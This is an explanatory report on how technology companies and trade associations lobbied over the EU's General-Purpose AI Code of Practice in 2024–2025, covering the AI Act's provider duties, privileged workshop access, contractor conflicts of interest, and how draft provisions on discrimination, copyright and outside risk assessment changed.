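# Tech industry lobbying on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 2024–2025

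## What is the Code of Practice, and why did companies care what it said?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can perform many different tasks and be built into other firms' products. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code for the European Commission, the EU's executive, between September 2024 and July 2025. It describes one way to comply with part of the AI Act, the EU's binding law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Technology companies, trade associations and the US government all lobbied over the Code during drafting. Its content mattered to them because the Act sets out the duties in a few short articles, and most of the working detail is in the Code.

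### What the law requires

The duties apply to "providers", meaning companies that develop a model and place it on the EU market. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on these models, the rules apply wherever a provider is based, so they cover OpenAI, Google and Meta as well as European developers. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

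Article 53 of the Act, in the final text from the Council of the EU (2024), gives every provider four main tasks:

- keep technical documentation of the model, covering its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and hand this over on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
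- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting a "reservation of rights", the notice by which authors and publishers opt their works out of data mining;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content that went into training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers are exempt from the first two tasks if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its architecture and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). They still need the copyright policy and the summary.

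Article 55 adds a second layer of duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act's broad definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, is a risk specific to the most capable models that significantly affects the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model falls into this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. It may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may also place a model in the class on its own initiative.

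The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders. The open-source exemption does not apply to such models.

### Why the law needed a code

The AI Act states these duties too generally for an engineer to act on. Article 55 calls for evaluations that follow standardised, state-of-the-art protocols but names no protocol. Article 53 requires a copyright policy but leaves its contents almost entirely open. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, points out that companies could meet such general duties by quite different technical means, and that stakeholders wanted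 different ones.

Their example is copyright, where rightsholders wanted the Code to impose strict technical measures on the use of protected works in training, while providers wanted more freedom. According to the briefing, the law was uncertain enough that the Code could have accommodated either approach. The final text expands the one clause in Article 53 into five measures. Under one of them, signatories commit to using web crawlers that follow robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what crawlers should not access, and to complying with other appropriate machine-readable opt-outs. Robots.txt was never meant for copyright, and rightsholders complain that it gives them too few options, but they have not agreed on a replacement. Marcelin and Apraxine cite a researcher's list of six other available standards.

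One of the 40 measures in the final Code covered the opt-out signals that a web crawler must honour. The choice of signals affects how much training data a company can collect. A company that had lost the argument over the AI Act itself in 2023 and 2024 could still gain or lose a good deal from details like this in the Code.

The finished document has three chapters, which the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* matches to articles of the Act. The Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to all providers. The first contains a standard form for documenting a model, and the second covers the provider's copyright policy. The Safety and Security chapter sets out how to manage systemic risk under Article 55 and applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

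The Code mostly does not cover the public summary of training data. Article 56 of the Act, which deals with codes of practice, lists the summary's level of detail among the issues a code should cover. But the AI Office developed the template for the summary itself while the Code was being drafted, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page recorded in March 2025. A provider that refuses to sign the Code must therefore still publish the summary.

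### What signing changes

The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties bind every provider, whether or not it signs. Signing changes how a company proves that it complies, and how closely the AI Office is likely to scrutinize it.

Signatories may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. In its questions and answers on signing, the Commission promises to focus enforcement for these companies on whether they keep to the Code, and to treat a signatory that has not implemented every commitment straight away as acting in good faith. There is no deadline for signing, and a company can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign each updated version, so signing in 2025 does not commit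 a company to a stricter text later.

In its notice of the Code's publication, the European Commission summed up the offer as less administrative burden and more legal certainty. That certainty is limited because the Code doesn't give companies the "presumption of conformity" that comes with following a harmonised standard, under which the authorities start by assuming that a company complies with whatever the standard covers. For this reason, the AI Omnibus, the law that amended the AI Act (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". In principle, a company could follow the Code in full and the AI Office could still find that it had broken the Act.

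The Act requires a company that does not sign the Code to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". In its answers on signing, the Commission says it expects the company to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the law, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. The company may also face more requests for information and for access to its models for evaluation, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

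The gap analysis is an expectation stated on a Commission question-and-answer page. The Act itself contains nothing so specific, so a provider could contest the expectation. But if the AI Office holds to it, the Code becomes the standard even for companies that reject the Code. Providers therefore had good reason to fight over the Code's wording whether or not they meant to sign.

Providers can also sign only part of the Code. Article 56 lets a provider whose models carry no systemic risk limit itself to the Article 53 commitments. The Commission goes further and lets providers opt out of individual chapters, but they then lose the Code's benefits for the duties those chapters cover. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

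### What would have happened without a code

Under Article 56(9) of the Act, if a code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office judged it inadequate, the Commission "may provide" common rules for the duties in Articles 53 and 55 through implementing acts. (The date comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*; the text that the Council adopted gave only the number of months.) Implementing acts are binding secondary legislation, so providers would have had to follow these rules. The European Commission (2024) mentioned this possibility in its call for participants, before drafting began.

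Companies that wanted the Code to collapse risked having the Commission replace it with mandatory rules, which would apply without their agreement. But the Commission did not have to use this power. If it did, its rules would have had to go through the examination procedure, in which, as Marcelin and Apraxine explain, a committee of experts from the member states can reject a draft by qualified majority. That takes time, and the duties would meanwhile have applied from August 2025 with no agreed detail. Some companies might have preferred a vague law to a detailed code, but a collapse would have been the worst result for a company that wanted to know in advance what the AI Office would accept.

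The original Act also gave the Commission a separate power to approve a finished code by implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU. The AI Omnibus abolished that power in July 2026, on the grounds that codes with such limited legal effect do not strictly need formal approval. An assessment that the code is adequate is now enough. The Omnibus kept both the fallback of common rules and the underlying duties. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page has the same four tasks as in 2024.

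### How the drafting worked

The AI Office, which ran the process, invited interested parties on 30 July 2024 to take part. A parallel public consultation drew more than 430 responses. According to the European Commission, nearly 1,000 participants attended the online opening plenary on 30 September: model providers, firms that build on the models, industry bodies, civil society organisations, rightsholders and academics. The Commission's announcement of July 2025, which Portugal's trade agency reprinted (Portugal Global, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*), gives a figure of over 1,000 stakeholders, and Marcelin and Apraxine give nearly 1,400 for the first round. The counts may cover different stages or different kinds of participant, and none of them measures how many people did more than attend.

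Four working groups divided up the subject. One covered transparency and copyright for all models. The other three covered the most capable models, with one group each for identifying and assessing systemic risks, technical ways of reducing them, and risk management within companies. The AI Office chose the groups' thirteen chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had applied. They wrote the Code in rounds, each time publishing a draft, taking comments in online meetings and in writing, and revising it. The member states followed the work through the AI Board, which represents them under the Act, and the European Parliament invited the chairs to report.

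The Commission described providers as the main addressees of the Code and, in every round, invited them to dedicated workshops with the chairs in addition to the plenary. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. Article 56(3) offers some support for treating providers differently. Under it, the AI Office may invite providers and national authorities "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, whereas civil society organisations, industry, academia and independent experts "may support the process". This difference in wording does not settle much, because on a literal reading the second group includes the thirteen experts who wrote the Code. The article also does not mention separate meetings, and under its next paragraph the AI Office must aim for codes that take due account of the needs and interests of all interested parties, including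 people affected by the models.

Article 56 did not require the chairs to reach a consensus, and participants had no vote. Anyone who wanted different wording had to persuade the chairs or the Commission, whose AI Office would assess the code. Providers also had leverage because only they could sign the code, and it would have served little purpose without signatures.

### Timeline

The Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force. In late March the Commission's schedule still showed a final version "from May". Around the deadline, Stieffatre reported in *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'* that, after heavy criticism and intense lobbying, publication had been postponed to "before August". The final code came out almost ten weeks late.

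Comment periods were short throughout. According to the European Commission, participants had until 15 January 2025 to respond in writing to the second draft, just under four weeks that included the Christmas holidays. They had 19 days to respond to the third, until 30 March, according to the Commission's notice of that draft. The dates of the first draft and of the start of enforcement below come from the Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) and *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

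| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | AI Office calls for participants |
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force |
| 30 September 2024 | Opening plenary; drafting begins |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline for the Code passes without a final text |
| 10 July 2025 | Commission publishes the final Code |
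| 1 August 2025 | AI Office and AI Board publish their assessments of the Code's adequacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Office begins enforcement; for these duties, it covers new models |
| 2 August 2027 | Enforcement extends to models already on the market before August 2025 |

The delay left 23 days between the final text and the start of providers' duties in August 2025. The duties were binding from that date, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026.

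## Who had access to the drafters, and what is the evidence?

The provider workshops gave companies a way to reach the Code's chairs that nobody else had. The European Commission itself announced the workshops, but most of the public information about how they worked comes from one investigation, *Coded for Privileged Access*, which Corporate Europe Observatory published with the German non-profit LobbyControl on 30 April 2025.

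Both organisations campaign against corporate influence on policy, and they argued that large technology firms had used structural advantages to get a weaker Code. They drew on interviews with insiders and on lobby papers, some of them confidential. The interviewees they name come from civil society and authors' organisations, and none is a chair or company employee. Several others spoke anonymously. Their account is therefore strongest on the plenaries, which their sources attended, and weaker on the provider workshops, which the named sources could not attend.

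### Two routes into the drafting

In October 2024, the AI Office described providers' access to the drafters in the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). The chairs would lead the workshop discussion and ask guiding questions, for example about providers' responses to the earlier consultation. Chatham House rules applied, so participants could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it. The Commission's timeline lists a fourth set of workshops for the week of 24 March 2025.

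According to Corporate Europe Observatory, fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees, which implies a total of a little over thirty. The list included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, along with European developers such as France's Mistral AI and Finland's Silo AI. It doesn't show who attended or spoke, and the large US share partly reflects where the companies that build these models are based.

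About 350 other organisations could attend only the online plenaries and working groups. They included representatives of European corporations and small firms as well as rights advocates and academics, so the workshops excluded much of business too. Participants submitted questions in advance through Slido, an audience polling tool, and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office normally took the top ten, though sources told the investigators that it sometimes avoided controversial ones. There was no chat, and participants could not unmute themselves. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a fundamental rights organisation, said they could react to other speakers only with emojis.

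The European Commission, in *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), described these meetings more generously, saying participants could give verbal feedback, ask the chairs questions and answer the chairs' questions in polls. This is compatible with Corporate Europe Observatory's account, which mentions speaking slots that participants had to apply for in advance, sometimes before they had seen the document under discussion. Participants could also argue at length in writing, and the chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft. The workshops additionally gave providers a conversation with the chairs, who could ask follow-up questions and get answers.

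Short deadlines were hardest on small organisations. Many civil society groups had one or two people to follow the whole process, and an anonymous source at an AI governance non-profit told the investigators that Big Tech's policy teams outnumbered those of all the civil society organisations combined. The investigators also complained that the third draft came nearly a month late and without notice. The Commission's own dates confirm most of the delay, since it had announced the draft for the week of 17 February 2025 and published it on 11 March.

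Ten days after that, EWC, CEATL and EFJ (2025), which represent Europe's writers, literary translators and journalists, called the consultation "increasingly hectic and still non-transparent" in a joint letter. They wrote it more than a month before the investigation appeared, so the complaint did not originate there. But the letter and the investigation are only partly independent evidence, because Nicole Pfister Fetz, who heads EWC, was one of the investigators' main named sources. She told them she had asked for a full list of individual participants and never received it. She wrote down the names she saw on screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

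The complaint about minutes is probably more serious. When the AI Office announced the first provider workshop, it promised high-level minutes to everyone in the plenary, and the Commission repeated the promise in December 2024. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that participants never received them. Without minutes, the other participants could not know what providers had asked for or respond before the next draft. The claim rests on unnamed sources, but if it is false, the Commission could easily disprove it by showing when it sent the minutes.

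Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft, in what was meant to be the last drafting round. The European Commission said in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) that the chairs planned to invite civil society and firms that build on the models to additional workshops. According to van der Geest, the groups heard at their workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

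The press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the negotiations on 2 April 2025. Agence Europe reported in *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations* that the group objected to the code's content, which had no safeguards for the right to information, and to "the tech industry's overwhelming influence in the process". Other groups shared the frustration but stayed. One representative told the investigators that taking part lent the process legitimacy, but that leaving might lower the minimum standards even further.

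### Was there a case for separate workshops?

In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. This was true by headcount, since thirty-odd of the nearly 400 organisations were providers. Corporate Europe Observatory dismisses the comparison as superficial because it ignores who could talk to the chairs directly. But numbers mattered in the working groups, where votes helped decide which questions were answered. A technical point that concerned only a few developers could easily have received too few votes, which is an argument for giving providers another way to raise it.

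Another reason to consult the companies that must comply is that they know how they train and test their models, so they can tell the chairs which measures are workable. The Code also needed their signatures. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, read Article 56(3) of the AI Act as giving providers the leading role and everyone else a supporting one. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Office gave providers direct access but also included civil society, which the Act did not require.

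These reasons for consulting providers closely don't explain why the minutes would have stayed private or why civil society had to wait until March 2025 for a workshop. Rightsholders also had technical knowledge of the opt-outs that the copyright measures addressed.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the criticism, telling Kroet (*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*) that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". Whether the workshops amounted to favouritism is a matter of judgement, but his statement about channels contradicts the Commission's announcements of dedicated workshops for providers.

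In August 2025, the Commission answered a French Senate opinion that raised concerns about how the Code was drafted and how transparent the process was. It said that the Code was a compromise shaped by more than a thousand stakeholders and that the experts had carefully analysed all their comments (European Commission, 2025). It added that it had passed the Senate's opinion to the experts before they finished. The letter did not mention the provider workshops.

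Large companies also had access to the Commission outside the drafting process, as Google's January meeting shows. SOMO, a Dutch research group that campaigns on corporate power, reports in *Innovation or irrelevance* that Big Tech companies met senior Commission staff more than once per working day in the first half of 2025, with AI the most frequent topic. The count covers meetings on all subjects, so it is evidence of general access but not of how often the Code was discussed. SOMO's main interviewee on AI lobbying was a researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory.

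### The contractors

The AI Office did not run the process alone. Under an existing framework contract from 2022, the Commission hired a consortium to support it: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. An earlier report had stated that Wavestone had no providers of general-purpose models among its clients. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found business ties between all three organisations and such providers:

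- **Wavestone** announced in 2023 that Microsoft had selected it to help French companies adopt Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. It won a Microsoft "Partner of the Year" award in late 2024, when it was already working on the Code. It had also worked with Google Cloud and was a partner of Amazon's cloud business.
- **Intellera** has belonged to the consultancy Accenture since April 2024. Accenture describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia.
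- **CEPS** counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. Members pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year before tax, and get access to its task forces and a say in its research priorities.

Much of this comes from the organisations' own statements, so the ties are well established, but they differ. A consultancy that earns money from installing Copilot has a commercial interest in the success of Microsoft's AI business, whereas a think tank with a broad corporate membership depends less on any one company. The earlier statement about Wavestone may even be literally true if a partner does not count as a client.

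How much the ties matter depends on what the contractors did. Insiders told the investigators that the consortium handled communications and relations with participants, and collected questions and input to prepare for meetings. Sources also said that it reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. This last task is sensitive because chairs with hundreds of submissions may rely on summaries, and whoever writes a summary decides what to leave out. The investigators offer no example of a slanted summary, and there is no evidence that any contractor wrote part of the Code.

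Wavestone would not say which tasks it had performed, citing its customers' privacy, and did not answer questions about conflicts of interest. Intellera, CEPS and the Commission had not replied by publication. An applicant has used AsktheEU, a website for requesting documents from EU institutions, to ask the AI Office for documents on Wavestone's and Intellera's tasks.

Under EU financial rules, the Commission must reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could compromise its independence in carrying out the contract, and the Commission had asked bidders to declare any conflict. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa who co-wrote a study of conflict-of-interest policies for the European Parliament, was more cautious than the groups that consulted him. He told them that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants, and that having ties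 "does not necessarily and automatically" create a conflict of interest. He thought the arrangement was not illegal but could be politically and democratically problematic. He wanted to know whether the consortium had declared its ties, and whether the Commission had accepted them or checked for itself, but neither answer is public.

On 4 June 2025, the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They said the Commission had not responded to their follow-up questions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). Kroet, in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that they argued the Commission should refuse a contract to any consultancy with a vested commercial interest. This is stricter than Demmke's reading but has some support in a 2020 case in which the Ombudsman warned against awarding policy-related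 contracts to companies with a stake in the market they advise on.

No outcome of the complaint appears to be public as of early December 2026. The complaint is easy to confuse with two other cases. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* concerns a complaint by a member of the European Parliament about energy reporting under the Code. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* concerns technical standards for AI and followed a separate complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory.

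### Who saw the late drafts?

The Commission published no further version between the third draft and the final Code, but it kept talking to companies. In *EU executive pushes on with AI models code of practice*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex on 10 June that bilateral discussions were taking place that week to secure the support of leading AI companies, which had still not seen the copyright parts. STM, a trade association for academic publishers, gives much the same account in *EU AI Act's Code of Practice and summary of training content*, perhaps from the same reporting. It relied on "latest reports" even for the expected publication date.

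On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made the stronger claim, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, that the Commission had given a small set of leading US companies bilateral meetings and "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". Paul Nemitz had retired that year as a senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati works on EU policy at The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. Both were well placed to hear about this, but they gave no source.

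Other reports support part of the claim. A week earlier, *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that developers of general-purpose models had received a streamlined draft of the rules on systemic risk. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that took part in the plenary, wrote in *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* that the final Code would be presented to companies at workshops on 2 and 3 July, including copyright provisions that had not previously been circulated. MEPs from several parties then wrote to the Commission, complaining about late changes to the text and asking why it had not consulted Parliament on them "while most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft" (quoted in Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

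Providers therefore probably saw late text that the Commission had not published. The claim that only US companies saw it remains an allegation. Bertuzzi's report does not limit the recipients to US firms. If "most providers" received the final draft, as the MEPs had heard, some must have been from outside the US, because US companies made up less than half of the workshop invitees. Gardhouse and colleagues repeated the concern about privileged US access in 2026, but this is not a second source, because Oueslati is one of the three co-authors and they cite only the 2025 article.

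## What did the companies ask for, and how far did the text move?

The companies mainly objected that the drafts went further than the AI Act. In a confidential lobby paper from early 2025, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a threat to AI innovation in the EU. Google and Microsoft made the same complaint in papers to member states. The quotations from all three papers come from an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that chose what to publish.

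Companies also objected to the Code publicly. In January 2025, eight digital trade associations told the European Commission that the Code would add requirements "not provided for in the scope of the AI Regulation", according to Stieffatre's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is “infeasible”* (2025). On 4 February, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of international affairs, called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" and said it created unnecessary obstacles for Western open-source models.

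### The case for a lighter code

*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper on the second draft in the German parliament's lobby register, gives the fullest short version of the argument. It complains that the drafters were bringing back "ideas that were debated and rejected during the legislative process". It gives only general examples, but the complaint fits well with the second draft's requirement that companies have outsiders assess some risks before releasing a model. Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation without saying who must do it.

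A later paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, developed this point. It noted that Recital 114 of the Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, lets providers choose internal or external testing as appropriate. It also argued that the science of evaluation was young and qualified assessors were few, so requiring external testing would use up limited safety resources without a clear benefit.

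The second complaint was about trade secrets. The first register paper objected to giving exact parameter counts and details of training infrastructure, energy use and data licensing deals. It proposed bands or categories as more appropriate for classifying models. It also raised concerns about carmakers, banks and drug companies that adapt models for their own use and already face strict rules in their sectors.

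They were just as critical of the second draft's key performance indicators (KPIs), which were meant to track whether a company was keeping its commitments. They said the KPIs created perverse incentives. One KPI was the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. A company could meet that target with badly chosen levels, as long as it explained them.

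Some of the industry's claims were weaker. The register paper asked that the copyright measures have no effect outside the EU, but the second draft based that reach on Recital 106 of the Act. In April 2025, the Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic and seven other associations from Central and Eastern Europe objected to a "blanket obligation" on search engines. The sentence they objected to only "encouraged" companies with search engines not to make a website harder to find because its owner had opted out of AI training. Their paper appears alongside *A Code of Practice that works for Europe*, a statement by fifteen digital associations.

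### What changed

The table compares the main demands with the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and the final chapters. The demands date from different stages, and the associations asked to delete the measure on memorised content only after they had seen the third draft.

| Issue | Demand | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
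|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal discrimination as a systemic risk | Make it optional | One of five risks that every signatory must treat as systemic | On a list "for potential consideration" | Signatories must consider it, but it is not one of the four specified systemic risks |
| Checks on third-party datasets | Limit them | Seek assurances of copyright compliance and check that they are plausible; failing that, sample the data | Reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers followed robots.txt | No such measure |
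| Copyright-infringing output | Delete the measure on memorised content | Best efforts to prevent overfitting; ban infringing uses | Reasonable efforts against memorisation that repeatedly leads to infringement; ban kept, except for open-source models | Appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards; ban kept, with a notice to users of open-source models |
| Outside risk assessment | Make it voluntary or delete it | Required for risks where the provider cannot show that its model adds none, or lacks expertise | Required before release unless the model is sufficiently safe | Outside evaluation required unless the model is as safe as an earlier one, or no qualified evaluator is available |
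| Public disclosure | Reduce it | Publish safety framework and model reports, or similar documents, with redactions | Publish only where necessary to assess and reduce systemic risk | Publish summaries, again only where necessary |
| Performance indicators | Make them less prescriptive | Included, as provisional examples | None | None |

Companies did best on third-party data, public disclosure and performance indicators. They got more on indicators than the register paper had asked for. They lost on outside assessment. The chairs weakened the text on discrimination and infringing output in March 2025, then strengthened it in July, though not always to its earlier strength.

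### Discrimination

The second draft committed signatories to treat five risks as systemic: large-scale cyber-attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of human oversight; and "large-scale, illegal discrimination". The discrimination category covered, for example, the widespread use of a model in high-stakes automated decisions that illegally disadvantaged large numbers of people, but it excluded deliberate misuse.

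Google and Microsoft both asked for assessment of discrimination risks to be optional, using identical wording according to Corporate Europe Observatory. In the third draft, the chairs cut the list of risks that providers had to assess to four and moved discrimination to an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration". A provider had to assess it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 objected that providers themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

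The change also affected outside assessment. In a joint letter published by the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025), civil society participants pointed out that outsiders would assess only the systemic risks the provider had identified. A provider that left discrimination off its list would therefore not need an outside assessment of that risk either.

The chairs gave two reasons. They wanted to focus the list on risks specific to these models' high-impact capabilities, and they thought other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, dealt better with some serious risks. The first reason fits the Act's definition of systemic risk, since much weaker models can discriminate too.

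But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) also cites research in which larger models understood a dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If other forms of bias also grow with model size, discrimination is at least partly a risk of advanced models. CDT disputed the second reason as well, arguing that existing digital laws would not cover these risks without specific protections in the Code. The Code's second draft had already included the concern that a single model could pass on discriminatory patterns to many products built on it.

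The final Code falls between the two drafts. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to draw on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes when they list the risks their model might pose. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, also describes fundamental rights as part of this step. The provider then decides which of the listed risks are systemic, but it must treat the four specified risks as systemic. Those four are much the same as in the third draft.

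A provider can therefore no longer ignore discrimination, but it can consider the risk and conclude that it isn't systemic. Google and Microsoft kept most of what they had gained, but the chairs strengthened the text elsewhere. They added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the possible sources of systemic risk, and restored the mention of democratic processes that the third draft had dropped from the description of harmful manipulation.

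### Copyright

Copyright was the hardest-fought part of the Code. In a document for the Swedish government, the employers' federation BusinessEurope called it the "make or break" chapter. A source at an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry's resistance on other subjects was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Google and Microsoft argued that the measures on third-party datasets and lawful access would "reverse the burden of proof in relation to copyright law", because companies would have to prove that they had complied.

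The third draft narrowed what companies had to check about third-party datasets. Under the second draft, they would have made "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to check the data's copyright status, whether the supplier had lawful access to it and whether its use fell within a legal exception. Under the third draft's copyright section, they only had to try to find out whether the supplier's crawlers had followed robots.txt, and checking the supplier's website could be enough. Corporate Europe Observatory presents the change as a move from "due diligence" to "reasonable efforts", which is misleading because the second draft already required only reasonable efforts.

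The Central and Eastern European associations objected even to that, because they didn't want developers to have to discard data when a supplier failed to answer. The chairs removed the measure from the final Code. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* cites lawyers who see this as a gap that could let unlawful content enter training data undetected. Rightsholders can still sue under copyright law, but they first have to find out that a company used their work.

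The chairs kept the ban on infringing uses in the third draft, though they exempted open-source models. They softened a separate measure against overfitting, which happens when a model learns its training material so closely that it can reproduce it. Companies had been expected to make best efforts to prevent this. Now they only had to make reasonable efforts, and only against memorisation that repeatedly led to infringing output. The campaigners also misdescribe this change, claiming in their report that the ban itself became a duty to make reasonable efforts.

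Others besides the companies wanted that change. *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025), by COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain and users' rights, described the copyright chapter's ambitions as "toned down quite a bit" and criticised the narrow focus on web crawling. But two weeks later COMMUNIA welcomed the end of the overfitting measure as a significant improvement for users. The think tank Bruegel (2025) considered the third draft still too restrictive on copyright, though it agreed that models should not directly reproduce protected works.

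The Central and Eastern European associations wanted the memorisation measure deleted, arguing that the risk arises in finished products and that Article 53 of the Act does not apply to those. The chairs kept the measure, and the final Code commits signatories to technical safeguards that prevent a model from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way.

The final text is also firmer on pirate websites. The third draft required companies to make reasonable efforts to keep their crawlers away from sites that European courts or authorities had recognised as piracy sites. The Swedish rightsholders' group Rättighetsalliansen warned in *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* that companies could freely copy from every other pirate site. It said there are many such sites and court cases take years. The final Code requires companies to exclude the recognised sites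 outright, but it still doesn't cover the rest.

The associations also wanted companies to consider opt-out signals other than robots.txt only if model developers had agreed to them. The third draft had asked for "best efforts" to respect other appropriate signals. The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out in *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* that the duty in EU copyright law is absolute, so a company could follow the Code and still break the law. The chairs dropped "best efforts" from the final version.

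Authors had asked for much more. Nina George, honorary president of the European Writers' Council (EWC), wanted companies to disclose every copyrighted title they had used, because without such a list authors could not file complaints or check whether companies had respected their opt-outs. The Code requires no such list. The third draft had also narrowed the complaints procedure. Rightsholders could no longer complain to a company about the unauthorised use of their works, only about its breaches of the Code's copyright section.

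### Demands that failed

One of industry's most persistent demands was to make outside assessment voluntary, which the chairs never did. In their notes to the second draft, the chairs recorded providers' fears that the measure was onerous and would lead to "a de facto pre-approval regime". Other participants wanted stricter rules than in the first draft. The chairs responded by defining when a company needed outside assessors and clarifying that it could disagree with the assessors' conclusions.

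The final Code still requires model evaluations as one part of risk assessment. A company may skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier model, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. A company that cannot find an evaluator must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. The second draft would only have required it to explain in its report why there had been no outside assessment.

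Industry also failed to shorten the list of systemic risks any further, and the final version still includes harmful manipulation and loss of control. The second register paper proposed demoting harmful manipulation, arguing that the risk depends on how companies use a model in a product and that the AI Act already bans manipulative techniques. The Central and Eastern European associations agreed and also dismissed loss of control as largely theoretical.

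Providers also disagreed about which risks to list. Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models, objected to the selected risks too in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft. But it wanted companies to be able to concentrate on "more immediate concerns" instead of trying to predict technology years ahead.

### Did the demands cause the changes?

The best evidence of a direct link is the chairs' own explanation in the second draft. They wrote that they had eased the rules on public disclosure after providers complained that publishing model reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. Providers had therefore influenced the text through the official consultation before Meta, Google and Microsoft criticised the second draft in their papers.

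The chairs narrowed disclosure again in the third draft, this time "to better align with the AI Act". They noted that publishing such documents was already common practice in the industry. The immediate effect may therefore have been small, but a signatory that stops publishing them can now argue that publication was unnecessary.

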